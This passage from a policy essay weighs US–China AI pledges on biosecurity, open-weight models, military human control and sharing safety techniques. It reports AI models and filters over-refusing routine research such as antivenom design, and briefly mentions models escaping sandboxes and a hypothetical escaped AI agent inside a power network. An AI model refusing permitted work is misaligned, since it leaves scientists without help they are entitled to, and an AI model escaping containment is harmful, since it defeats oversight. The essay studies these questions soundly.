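If American companies refuse to help these groups and Chinese companies do not, China gains no military advantage, because the United States has given up nothing that its armed forces use. China also puts itself in danger, because an engineered virus that spread between people would be hard to keep out of either country, as Covid-19 was. Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that people could misuse a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

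This argument is weaker for agents that do not spread from person to person. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, all in the United States, and Beijing might worry less about a group that planned a similar attack there. But that would weaken only China's reason for keeping the pledge, because American refusals would still protect Americans from such an attack.

If China cheats, however, it could gain customers, because scientists who cannot get answers from American models may turn to Chinese ones. Something similar has happened in computer security. According to the Russian business magazine Inc., Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to fight off a cyberattack because safeguards made closed American models refuse to help. In the sum for a stand-alone pledge, the harm to the United States from China's extra business belongs in *g*, and the harm from obstructing American scientists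 belongs in *c*.

### How companies would keep the promise

Since companies run the models, a government can keep this pledge only by getting companies to act. The two main ways to make a model refuse are to train it to decline dangerous requests and to run separate filters on the developer's own servers that check each question and answer.

Refusals should be narrow, because most questions about biology are harmless. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, has built a test that shows where the lines might go. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 questions written by 15 experts:

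- 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, which models should not give to the general public.
- 149 concern research that people could misuse, which models should discuss only with scientists whose identity and work the company has checked.
- 144 concern ordinary biology or harmless questions about risky subjects, which models should always answer.

The second group requires vetted access, so a company has to check who its users are and keep checking. An insider at a genuine laboratory could still pass these checks.

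Companies also have to protect their models' weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters.

The last measure, screening DNA orders, is outside the AI industry. Laboratories commonly order DNA from specialist suppliers, many of which check the order and the customer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call this a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. They also warn that AI design tools are straining existing checks. Screening is valuable even if China breaks its pledge, because an American supplier can stop a dangerous order from a buyer who got advice from a Chinese model.

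A pledge that covered only chatbots would leave out specialised design tools that work with proteins or genes. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 advanced tools closely and classed some as potentially dangerous. Of the potentially dangerous tools, 61.5% were fully open source.

### How much help the models give

Refusals matter little if models would not help much anyway. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best laboratory evidence on how much they help. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from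 its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the group without AI (6.6%) completed them. AI did not significantly improve the completion rate. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

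The AI group did better on some other measures. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could instead have made success less likely.

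The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was easier than a real plot in one way, because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a terrorist would have to find, and harder in another, because participants had to stop after eight weeks.

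The trial also used old models. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The safety filters were off, so refusals cannot explain the weak result. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models is known.

Results from computer-based tasks are more worrying. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. According to another analysis they cite, researchers have exaggerated how much novices' lack of hands-on skill protects the public.

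Developers treat their newer models as more dangerous. Marshall and colleagues summarise several assessments from 2025 and 2026:

- Anthropic strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to make known biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached its next threshold, which concerns help to experts and new kinds of weapon.
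- OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for biological and chemical capability.
- Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning level but not its critical one.

Companies make these judgements about their own products, often as a precaution. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview also includes measurements from a planning exercise with 33 biologists. Experts scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

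The people who gain most from AI may already have some training. Chan and colleagues think that lone individuals are still held back by the practical work, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment and so make better use of a model's answers. A company that considers only complete beginners could underestimate the benefit of refusing to help.

### Scientists who cannot get answers

Refusals can obstruct legitimate research. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave 61 routine tasks adapted from published research to 16 combinations of AI models and software. Each combination refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks. One task called for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which is the kind of work scientists do to develop antivenom.

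The researchers also wrote 46 fictional requests that contained a real hazard, and nearly every combination refused these less often than the routine tasks. Filters on the companies' servers caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues work for biotechnology companies, which would benefit from fewer refusals, but they accept that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. Marshall and colleagues found far fewer refusals, with most of the 52 models they tested answering more than 98% of their harmless questions. The results are compatible because Wintermute and colleagues drew on specialised research that often mentions viruses and toxins. Most students will rarely be refused. Refusals mainly hinder scientists who work with dangerous organisms, including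 some who develop vaccines and treatments.

Being stricter does not always make a model safer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared models on matched questions about harmless and dangerous proteins. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions at telling the two apart, and no better at catching dangerous requests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, made Gemini 3.1 Pro much stricter on high-risk questions while its answers to harmless ones barely changed. It refused 45.5% of high-risk questions in one run of the BioTIER test and 73.5% in another a few weeks later.

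Vetted access can further reduce the downside of refusals, but the checks cost money. In November 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, and Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its models.

### When refused users switch models

A terrorist refused by one model can try another. Suppose that 60% of people seeking help with biological weapons would first try American models, and that 70% of those refused would switch to a Chinese open-weight model. American refusals would then stop 30% of the 60%, or 18% of all attempts, which is much less than 60% but still a benefit.

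To see whether refusing is worthwhile, suppose that over ten years AI-assisted attempts would do the United States 100 points of harm, filters and obstructed research would do 5, and China's extra business would do 1.

| Share of refused users who switch | Attempts stopped | Loss if cheated on |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | −36 |
| 70% | 18% | −12 |
| 90% | 6% | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 6 |

The pledge is worth keeping alone until more than 90% of refused users switch.

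In the table, anyone who cannot get a model's help gives up, but in practice he may carry on with the internet. If AI makes an attempt only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as in the laboratory trial, refusing removes about 29% of the harm from the 18% of attempts, so the benefit falls to about 5 points and the pledge narrowly fails. If AI made success four times as likely, the benefit would be 13.5 points and the pledge would pass easily. A government might also put the harm far above 100 points, since an engineered epidemic could kill millions. At 1,000 points, the benefit would be about 51 points even if AI made success only 1.4 times as likely.

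Nobody knows how many refused users would switch to another model, but many could. The least cautious model in the BioTIER test answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should not answer for the general public. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones. It concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are freely available.

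That conclusion goes a little too far. BioTIER tests whether a model gives the requested information, not how accurate or useful the answer is. Many of the least cautious models were older or smaller, so a terrorist who switches to one may get worse help. Even if the lead is only four months, refusals give governments that long to prepare for each new ability, for example by updating checks on DNA orders.

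Some people who switch models after a refusal would not need a Chinese one. Weidener and colleagues put the same questions to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model's developer predicted its refusal rate, but the developer's home region did not. An American pledge would therefore do more good if it covered every American developer, including those whose models rarely refuse today.

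### Open models and the cost to China

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot put a filter between the model and its users, stop them from removing its safeguards, or recall downloaded copies. Its main choices are to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, weaken the model's biological skills before release, or keep the weights private. Chan and colleagues report that leaving out such data has not been enough on its own.

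Chinese developers depend on open release far more than most American rivals do. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that Chinese officials value open models for modernising industry and softening the effect of American chip controls. They add that Chinese companies' models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, although China blocks the site.

The same pledge could therefore stand alone for the United States and be conditional for China. Suppose China's benefit is also 18 points, it also loses 5 points through filters and obstructed research, and its *g* is 1. If the pledge required Chinese companies to stop publishing weights altogether, and China lost another 15 points as a result, its net loss if cheated on would be 20 + 1 − 18 = 3. If they had to withhold only the few models that gave serious biological uplift, and China lost 3 points instead of 15, the sum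 would be 8 + 1 − 18 = −9, and China would do better to keep the pledge whatever the United States did.

The second version is also more politically realistic. Brookings argues that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as a hidden attempt to hold back its AI industry. Such pressure would also contradict the Trump administration's policy of encouraging open models.

Chinese companies have started to restrict their AI models without a pledge. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model and, according to Inc., also limited its biological skills so that it could not turn its knowledge into practical laboratory instructions. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned that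 models' biological abilities would soon be able to do harm.

These steps suggest that China would give up less by making a pledge, but they are not mainly about biology. In October, the Commerce Ministry announced a draft ban on exporting some AI tools, aimed at systems that can attack infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The ban might also restrict the use abroad of "world-leading" language models. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. A government that keeps its best models for itself may still publish a weaker one that could help a terrorist.

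American developers also publish model weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B refused 47.1% of the high-risk questions in the original BioTIER test, the most of any open model tested. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 88.9% for the American company's own open model, which answered 81.5% of harmless requests. That figure cannot be compared directly with the BioTIER result because it comes from a different test, covers several kinds of harm and also counts replies that steer the user elsewhere. Better refusals in open models will stop careless users and some impatient ones, but not a skilled group that can modify the model, so the pledge needs a rule on which models companies may publish.

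Such a rule could require a developer to test how much a model would help someone make biological weapons before publishing its weights, and to keep them private if the result is above a threshold set by the developer's own government. Loke and Casper point out that researchers anywhere can check whether an open model meets a standard. Each country could therefore check the other's published models without entering its laboratories. The governments could agree on the broad aim without exchanging test questions, and Singer warns them not to share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger.

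### What international law already requires

The United States and China already have legal duties in this area under the Biological Weapons Convention. Article IV requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from developing or acquiring biological weapons. Article III bans members from transferring such weapons to anyone, but its ban on helping others make them mentions only states and international organisations, not terrorist groups.

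Resolution 1540 filled that gap, with both countries voting for it. It binds all UN members and has three main requirements:

- States must not give any form of support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- States must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make or acquire these weapons, or to help others do so.
- States must control related materials, equipment and technology, including through export controls.

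A new pledge not to knowingly use AI models to help terrorists make biological weapons would change nothing, because a state whose official did this would already be breaking the resolution.

The resolution is less clear about AI companies, which did not offer such models in 2004. A company that publishes a model's weights for everyone has not set out to support terrorists, even if a terrorist downloads them. The duty to control technology applies to items covered by international arrangements or national control lists, so it may not apply to a model that is on no list. The resolution also calls for "appropriate effective" measures and lets each state decide what those are.

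An AI pledge would therefore be useful mainly if it listed refusals and filters for models that companies run themselves, tests before they publish weights, protection against theft, and screening of DNA orders. Such a pledge would still be easier to break unnoticed than a rule about published models alone, because outsiders cannot see every filter on a company's server or every check by a DNA supplier. Neither the convention nor the resolution has inspectors who could verify them.

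States already report on their laws and controls to the UN committee that follows up Resolution 1540. The United States and China could each start by adding a section on AI models to their next report, without negotiating new wording or waiting for the other.

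## Pledges that look free but carry a cost

Pledges to hold back dangerous models, keep humans in control in war, share safety techniques, and keep talking sound as harmless as those examined so far, but they can put the country that keeps them at a far greater disadvantage. For example, a developer that adds a filter to its chatbot loses some customers, while one that keeps the chatbot off the market loses all of them for as long as the promise lasts.

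### Holding back a model that fails its tests

The best evidence on this promise comes from Anthropic, which in September 2023 published a policy of pausing the development and release of models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures the company will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

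The split looks much like the one between stand-alone and conditional pledges. Anthropic kept its existing protections against helping people make biological weapons, which it said it had put in place alone and at reasonable cost (Anthropic, 2026). It now only recommends the much stronger security needed to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. It would still delay a highly capable model if it were clearly ahead, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

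Governments can draw only limited lessons from this case. Anthropic rewrote the policy because it expected to be undercut, though it acknowledged in the text that this had not yet happened. Unclear test results and a political climate hostile to regulation contributed too. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had always let the company loosen its safeguards in some circumstances, at first only in an extreme emergency and later whenever a less careful rival was about to reach the same level. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 without waiting for others to do the same, so a company can pause briefly on its own.

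Under the payoff test, the length of the delay matters. Suppose testing shows that an American model could help criminals break into hospitals. Keeping it off the market spares the United States 2 points of harm a month. After four months, a Chinese open-weight model can do the same, criminals switch to it, and holding back the American model prevents no further harm. Throughout the delay, the United States loses 1 point a month from lost sales and ground lost to Chinese companies.

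| Model held back for | Benefit (*b*) | Cost (*c* + *g*) | Loss if cheated on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 months | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| 8 months | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 months | 8 | 12 | 4 |

With these invented figures, the promise is worth keeping for up to eight months even if the other side cheats, and it works best if the company releases the model once its rival has caught up. A promise to hold the model back "until it is safe" has no such limit. The company would give up even more by promising to stop training.

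A heavy penalty for failing a test can also make the result less reliable. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had a reason under its old policy not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Officials who had promised Beijing to withhold any model that failed would feel the same pressure to pass it. The pledge to test is worth more if the consequence of failing is short and bearable.

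The new policy also contains a conditional version. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the model's risks, it will match them, and delay its own models until it does. Washington could make Beijing the same offer, but would struggle to get the evidence. American researchers can test China's open-weight models, but not the models that Chinese laboratories keep private.

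### Human control in war

The promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, passes the test easily. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war for him, so *b* is very large. A government gives up almost nothing by forgoing such a machine, unless it fears that a first strike would kill its leaders and wants a system that could retaliate without them. Experts on both sides had backed the idea in an unofficial dialogue, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Neither government can easily check how the other uses AI in its nuclear command system, but each would want to keep this promise even if it knew the other had broken it.

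The 2026 understanding on "major military operations" is different, because speed can decide who wins a conventional war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. The Pentagon also revised its guidance on choosing targets in April to say that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. The United States is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a component in each service, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare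 Command*.

How much a compliant force would lose depends on what a person has to approve. Leaders take days or weeks to decide on an invasion, so requiring a human signature causes no meaningful delay. Defending a ship allows much less time. A missile flying at about 300 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds. If ten arrive together and an officer needs 20 seconds to check each one, there is time to check only five before the rest hit.

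| What a person must approve | *b* | *c* | *g* | Loss if cheated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start of a major operation | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Each attack on a new target | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Every shot, including at incoming missiles | 6 | 5 | 15 | 14 |

These figures are also invented. They assume that most of the benefit comes from preventing an unintended war, and that a slower army loses more with each decision it has to refer to a person. Bessent's broadest wording, "any military decisions", would put the pledge in the last row, while his narrowest, that no major operation should be launched without a human involved, would put it in the first.

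Neither government has said which it means. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

An operation's size is a poor guide to whether it is "major". An AI system that quietly attacked a nuclear command network could be more dangerous than a large air raid, so the text should list targets as well as kinds of operation. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University would also protect energy, finance and health care, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. He also wants an agreed definition of "meaningful human control", because without one both countries could claim to have it while giving their machines very different degrees of autonomy.

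South China Morning Post's *China, US agree on AI risks* (2023) recounts that China called in a 2021 position paper for people to be able to suspend an AI weapon at any time. Washington thought "meaningful human control" vague and preferred "a responsible human chain of command". The Chinese version, though it may sound stricter and safer, requires a radio link that an enemy can jam. An army that kept to it would have to ground any drone it could not recall, while a cheating rival flew its own. The American version would restrict an army less, but an officer could satisfy it by signing whatever the computer recommends. Liao warned that commanders under pressure could come to do this.

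A workable sentence would ask for real approval beforehand and would not require constant contact:

> No AI system will begin an attack on the other country's territory, armed forces, nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure unless a named commander, given time to refuse, has approved the attack's targets, area and duration. This does not apply to weapons that shoot down incoming missiles or drones.

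That pledge is probably worth keeping today even if the other side cheats. It may not be in ten years, if winning a war depends on attacks that no commander has time to approve. The Pentagon's revised guidance suggests that its planners take this possibility seriously, so the two governments should review the pledge every few years.

### Sharing safety techniques

Many ways of making a model safer also make it more useful. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and thinks the United States would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. An accident with a Chinese model could hurt Americans, so the United States would benefit from the added safety and lose only a little of its lead.

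Suppose there is a 10% chance of a Chinese accident that would do the United States 40 points of harm, so the expected harm is 4 points. Sharing a technique that cuts the risk by a quarter avoids 1 point of that harm. Suppose the technique also raises Chinese capability by 2%, and each 1% does the United States 0.3 points of harm, for a total of 0.6. Sharing then leaves the United States 0.4 points better off, even if China never shares anything in return. If China would soon have found the technique anyway, the benefit and the harm are both smaller, but sharing is still worthwhile.

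The US loses by sharing the technique if Chinese companies take the 2 percent capability gain without the 25 percent safety gain. With these figures, sharing is worthwhile only if there is at least a 60% chance that they use the technique as intended. They have their own reasons to avoid accidents, but a company in a hurry might not take the time to use the technique for safety. The best techniques to share are therefore those whose safety and capability gains cannot be separated, or those that do not improve capability at all.

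Before sharing a real technique, a laboratory can estimate its effects on safety and capability by running the same model with and without it, on safety tests and on ordinary tasks. These estimates can still mislead. Cutting sandbox escapes from 4 to 3 in 1,000 tests is a 25 percent improvement, and so is cutting them from 400 to 300, but the second cut prevents a hundred times as many escapes. A technique that raises scores by 2 percent on one set of tasks may also raise them much more on another, such as hacking.

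Advice on containment, such as letting test agents reach only approved network addresses, makes accidents less likely and does almost nothing to make the model more capable. The detailed tasks in a hacking or biology test are riskier to share, because a rival could use them to train the ability that the test is meant to detect. Methods that make models follow instructions more reliably fall in between. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them less likely to give harmful replies, but it also helped turn them into popular products. A government would want to examine each of these methods separately.

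Sheehan recommends watching this balance closely and discussing broader approaches to testing where technical exchange is too risky. He also expects that some safety breakthroughs may come from China. This gives reason to hope that sharing becomes mutual, but it belongs in *r* and should not decide whether the United States shares first.

### Talk that hardens into limits

The R Street Institute warns that even talking carries risks. It argues that the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan left openly, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke in secret, both began as sensible conversations. The secret breach was worse because the states that complied did not know they had a problem. The institute expects cheating on AI to be hard to detect because AI has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage.

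The institute also distrusts the negotiators, because finance ministries are used to frameworks, commitments and measurable targets, and officials at a summit need something to announce. Once the United States has volunteered a limit on its own companies, other countries can use it to catch up. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each step looks small and refusing the next one looks like bad faith.

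Events since May offer some support for the worry that one pledge leads to broader ones. In six months, the governments moved from agreeing to talk to an incident channel and then to an understanding on military AI. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). But he rejected rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and his administration had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the summit. So far the language has shifted toward regulation, but American companies have accepted no limits.

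The history is also less damning than the institute suggests. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the convention existed. Its navy was still below the naval treaties' limits in 1934, when Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act to build up to them, so the treaties were not the only cause of its weakness.

An exit clause is the usual protection against drift, but it does not give a country back the time it has lost. The Washington Naval Treaty had such a clause. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later. The other parties were then free to build, but ships take years to design and launch.

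A better clause would make the promise lapse every year unless each government chose to renew it. Suppose that talks bring the United States 1 point of benefit but have a 20% chance of leading to a cap on computing power like the one described earlier. If China cheats on the cap, the United States loses 11 points, so the expected harm is 2.2 points and the talks leave it 1.2 points worse off. If the 11 points build up evenly over five years and the cap lapses after one, the expected harm falls to 0.44 points, and the talks are worth having again.

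That works only if officials are willing to let a bad promise lapse. On the same figures, they would have to do so within a little over two years, and governments often renew commitments out of habit. The annual review should therefore ask whether the United States would still want to keep the promise if China had been cheating all year. Officials in Washington can answer that without first establishing whether China has complied, which nobody can settle.

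The escape clause must also be easy to see. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, discussed the change in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One critic replied that employees had described the old policy as binding, and that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can change it at any time. Karnofsky answered that he had always written about such commitments as a route to regulation and had discussed escape clauses openly. Williams and Freund agree with most of Anthropic's reasons, but note that the change made some people trust the company less. A government that intends to leave if the race tightens should say so in the main text.

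### Wording that adds a cost

An official reading a draft can look for the phrases in the middle column below. Each one raises *c* or *g*, often without changing what the promise appears to be about.

| Cheaper wording | Costlier wording | What the change adds |
|---|---|---|
| "test a model" | "withhold a model until it is safe" | Puts the model's whole value at risk |
| "before release" | "before further training" | Delays every later model |
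| "for up to 60 days" | "until both sides are satisfied" | Lets the rival prolong the delay |
| "models that give serious help with biological weapons" | "advanced models" | Catches many harmless models |
| "launch an attack on" a list of targets | "any military decision" | Slows defence against missiles |
| "describe containment methods" | "exchange tests and results" | Reveals abilities and weaknesses |
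| "lapses after a year unless renewed" | "remains in force until both sides agree to end it" | Gives the rival a veto over leaving |

A draft might begin with this sentence:

> Neither side will develop or release an advanced AI model until it is safe.

It uses four of the costlier ideas at once. It covers training as well as release, applies to every advanced model, sets no time limit and has no end date. It also leaves open who decides what "safe" means. A redraft could keep the aim and lose most of the cost:

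> For one year, each government will test the models that its companies submit before release to see whether they give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a model fails, the government will ask the company to hold it back for up to 60 days while the company adds safeguards. Each government may renew the pledge for itself.

With the figures from the hospital example, the United States would lose about 2 points from a 60-day delay and save about 4. The pledge uses "ask" because current American policy gives the government no general power to block a release. If Congress changed that, negotiators could replace "ask" with "require" without lengthening the delay.

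## What a pledge adds when a state would act the same way without it

If a government benefits from testing its AI models or staffing a crisis line even if the other side does not, it has a reason to do so without a pledge. A sceptic can therefore argue that the pledge adds nothing, and research on treaties and signalling gives that argument considerable support.

### Good marks for easy music

In the early 1990s several legal and political scholars reported that states keep most of the agreements they sign, with little threat of punishment. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that this is less encouraging than it sounds, because governments choose what to sign and rarely spend years negotiating something they expect to break. In its example, a school board member counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which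 has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with less practice may have chosen easier pieces.

To compare agreements fairly, one needs to know how far each makes states depart from what they would have done without it, which Downs and his co-authors call depth. By this measure some famous agreements were shallow. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The second such agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

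Shallow agreements need little enforcement because cheating brings little gain. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each side responds to cheating by suspending the deal for two periods, but even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A stand-alone pledge also needs little enforcement, so a perfect record of keeping it would prove very little.

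Governments do not always act in their own interest, though the sceptic assumes they do. Washington would gain from hearing quickly about AI incidents, yet no general federal law makes AI companies report them. China would gain from testing whether its models help people hack or build biological weapons, but it designed its compulsory checks for other purposes. A pledge to do these things can therefore be worth keeping even if the other side cheats and still be deep, in that it changes what the government does. The same pledge can be deep for one country and shallow for the other.

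### Treaties that select the willing

Even if states behave better after signing, the signature may not be the cause. The best-known dispute concerns Article VIII of the treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in which signatories promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as buying foreign currency to pay for imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than other members.

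Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same records, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The share of eventual signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over about the four years before signing. The IMF also usually urged a country to sign only after it had lifted its restrictions. After accounting for unmeasured differences between signatories and other states, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein found that signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that the treaty mainly screened out states that would not have complied.

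Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disagreed in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argue that a government planning to sign may change its policy early because it expects others to hold it to its word, so the treaty causes some of the early change. They also found a statistical fault in von Stein's method. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, the estimated effect was close to Simmons's original figure. In their matched sample, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the four years before signing.

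The size of the effect remains in dispute, but both sides assume that joining takes effort. Von Stein emphasizes the effort of meeting the entry conditions, while Simmons and Hopkins emphasize the political work of ratifying a treaty. The AI promises between Washington and Beijing required neither. Any government could have signed the September lists, whatever it intended, so signing them is weak evidence of a government's intentions.

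### When free words carry information

Cheap talk is a statement that an insincere speaker could make as easily as a sincere one. Whether it is informative depends on what the speaker wants the listener to believe. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that can offer an applicant, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in a job that is too easy and miserable in one that is too hard, she will tell the truth and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always say she is able, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

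A Chinese promise to test AI models for help with biological weapons seems worthless as evidence that China will test them, because Beijing would want Washington to believe the promise either way. A warning that a Chinese AI agent has escaped and is inside an American power company's network is more credible, because both governments usually want someone to stop the agent.

Most messages fall between these extremes. Suppose an incident is equally likely to have any seriousness from 0 to 100, and a government reporting one wants its rival to think it 10 points less serious than it is. If governments exchanged exact scores, the sender would take off 10 points, the rival would add them back, the sender would take off 20, and the scores would soon mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that vaguer messages can still convey information.

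In this example two messages work: "minor" for anything below 70 and "serious" for anything above. A rival who hears "minor" assumes 35, the middle of that range, and one who hears "serious" assumes 85. A government with an incident at 65 would like its rival to think 55, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it truthfully says "minor". With an incident at 75 it would like the rival to think 65, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully says "serious". If governments wanted to play incidents down by only 1 point, a scale of seven levels would work. If they wanted to play them down by 25 points or more, the rival could learn nothing from any message. An incident channel between rivals should therefore use a few broad levels instead of a precise score.

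A government's promise about its own good conduct needs some sacrifice or penalty behind it. As *Demonstrating Restraint* recounts, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to provide this in 1997. A state can tie its hands, so that it will be penalized later if it breaks its word, or it can sink costs, by giving up something now that it will not get back. Andrew Kydd, who studies trust between states, similarly argued that a gesture reassures others if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by making it. A promise to do what a state would do anyway involves no such sacrifice or penalty.

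Cheap talk sometimes influences people more than this theory predicts. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) ran laboratory games with money at stake and found that costless threats could substantially affect behaviour. Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* examines how Russia came to expect German support for Austria-Hungary after a diplomatic exchange with Bismarck. Trager argues that a state with little will to act can have good reason not to bluff. A bluff might, for example, lead the other side to prepare for a conflict that the bluffer wanted to avoid. But both works concern threats. A false reassurance about testing is more tempting than a bluff, because it leads the other side to relax.

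### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan accepts much of the sceptic's case and builds on it. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks from its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. He expects the decisions that matter most to be made inside each country, and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. Meetings are meant to help both sides build safer systems and to show each what the other is doing. Each side can also learn from the other's policies. Sheehan thinks American officials could study China's registration of models and its use of experts from industry, universities and government to write technical standards, without copying its controls on speech.

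Bucknall and colleagues make a similar distinction between coordination, in which states pursue common goals "independently and in parallel", and collaboration, in which they do the work together. Their example of coordination is a statement on AI that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul. Joint tests by the American and British AI safety institutes were an example of collaboration.

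Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, argue that Biden and Xi acted in parallel when they promised at Lima in 2024 to keep nuclear decisions in human hands. Each president thought the policy was a good idea for his own reasons, not because the other had adopted it. By their account, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not the policy itself. MacCarthy and Schonander offer this as a model for later understandings, in contrast to a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's.

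The Lima promise probably scores zero on depth, since neither government is known to have planned to let a machine launch its missiles. Downs and his co-authors see nothing wrong with a shallow agreement in itself, but they object to treating its success as proof that harder agreements will work without enforcement.
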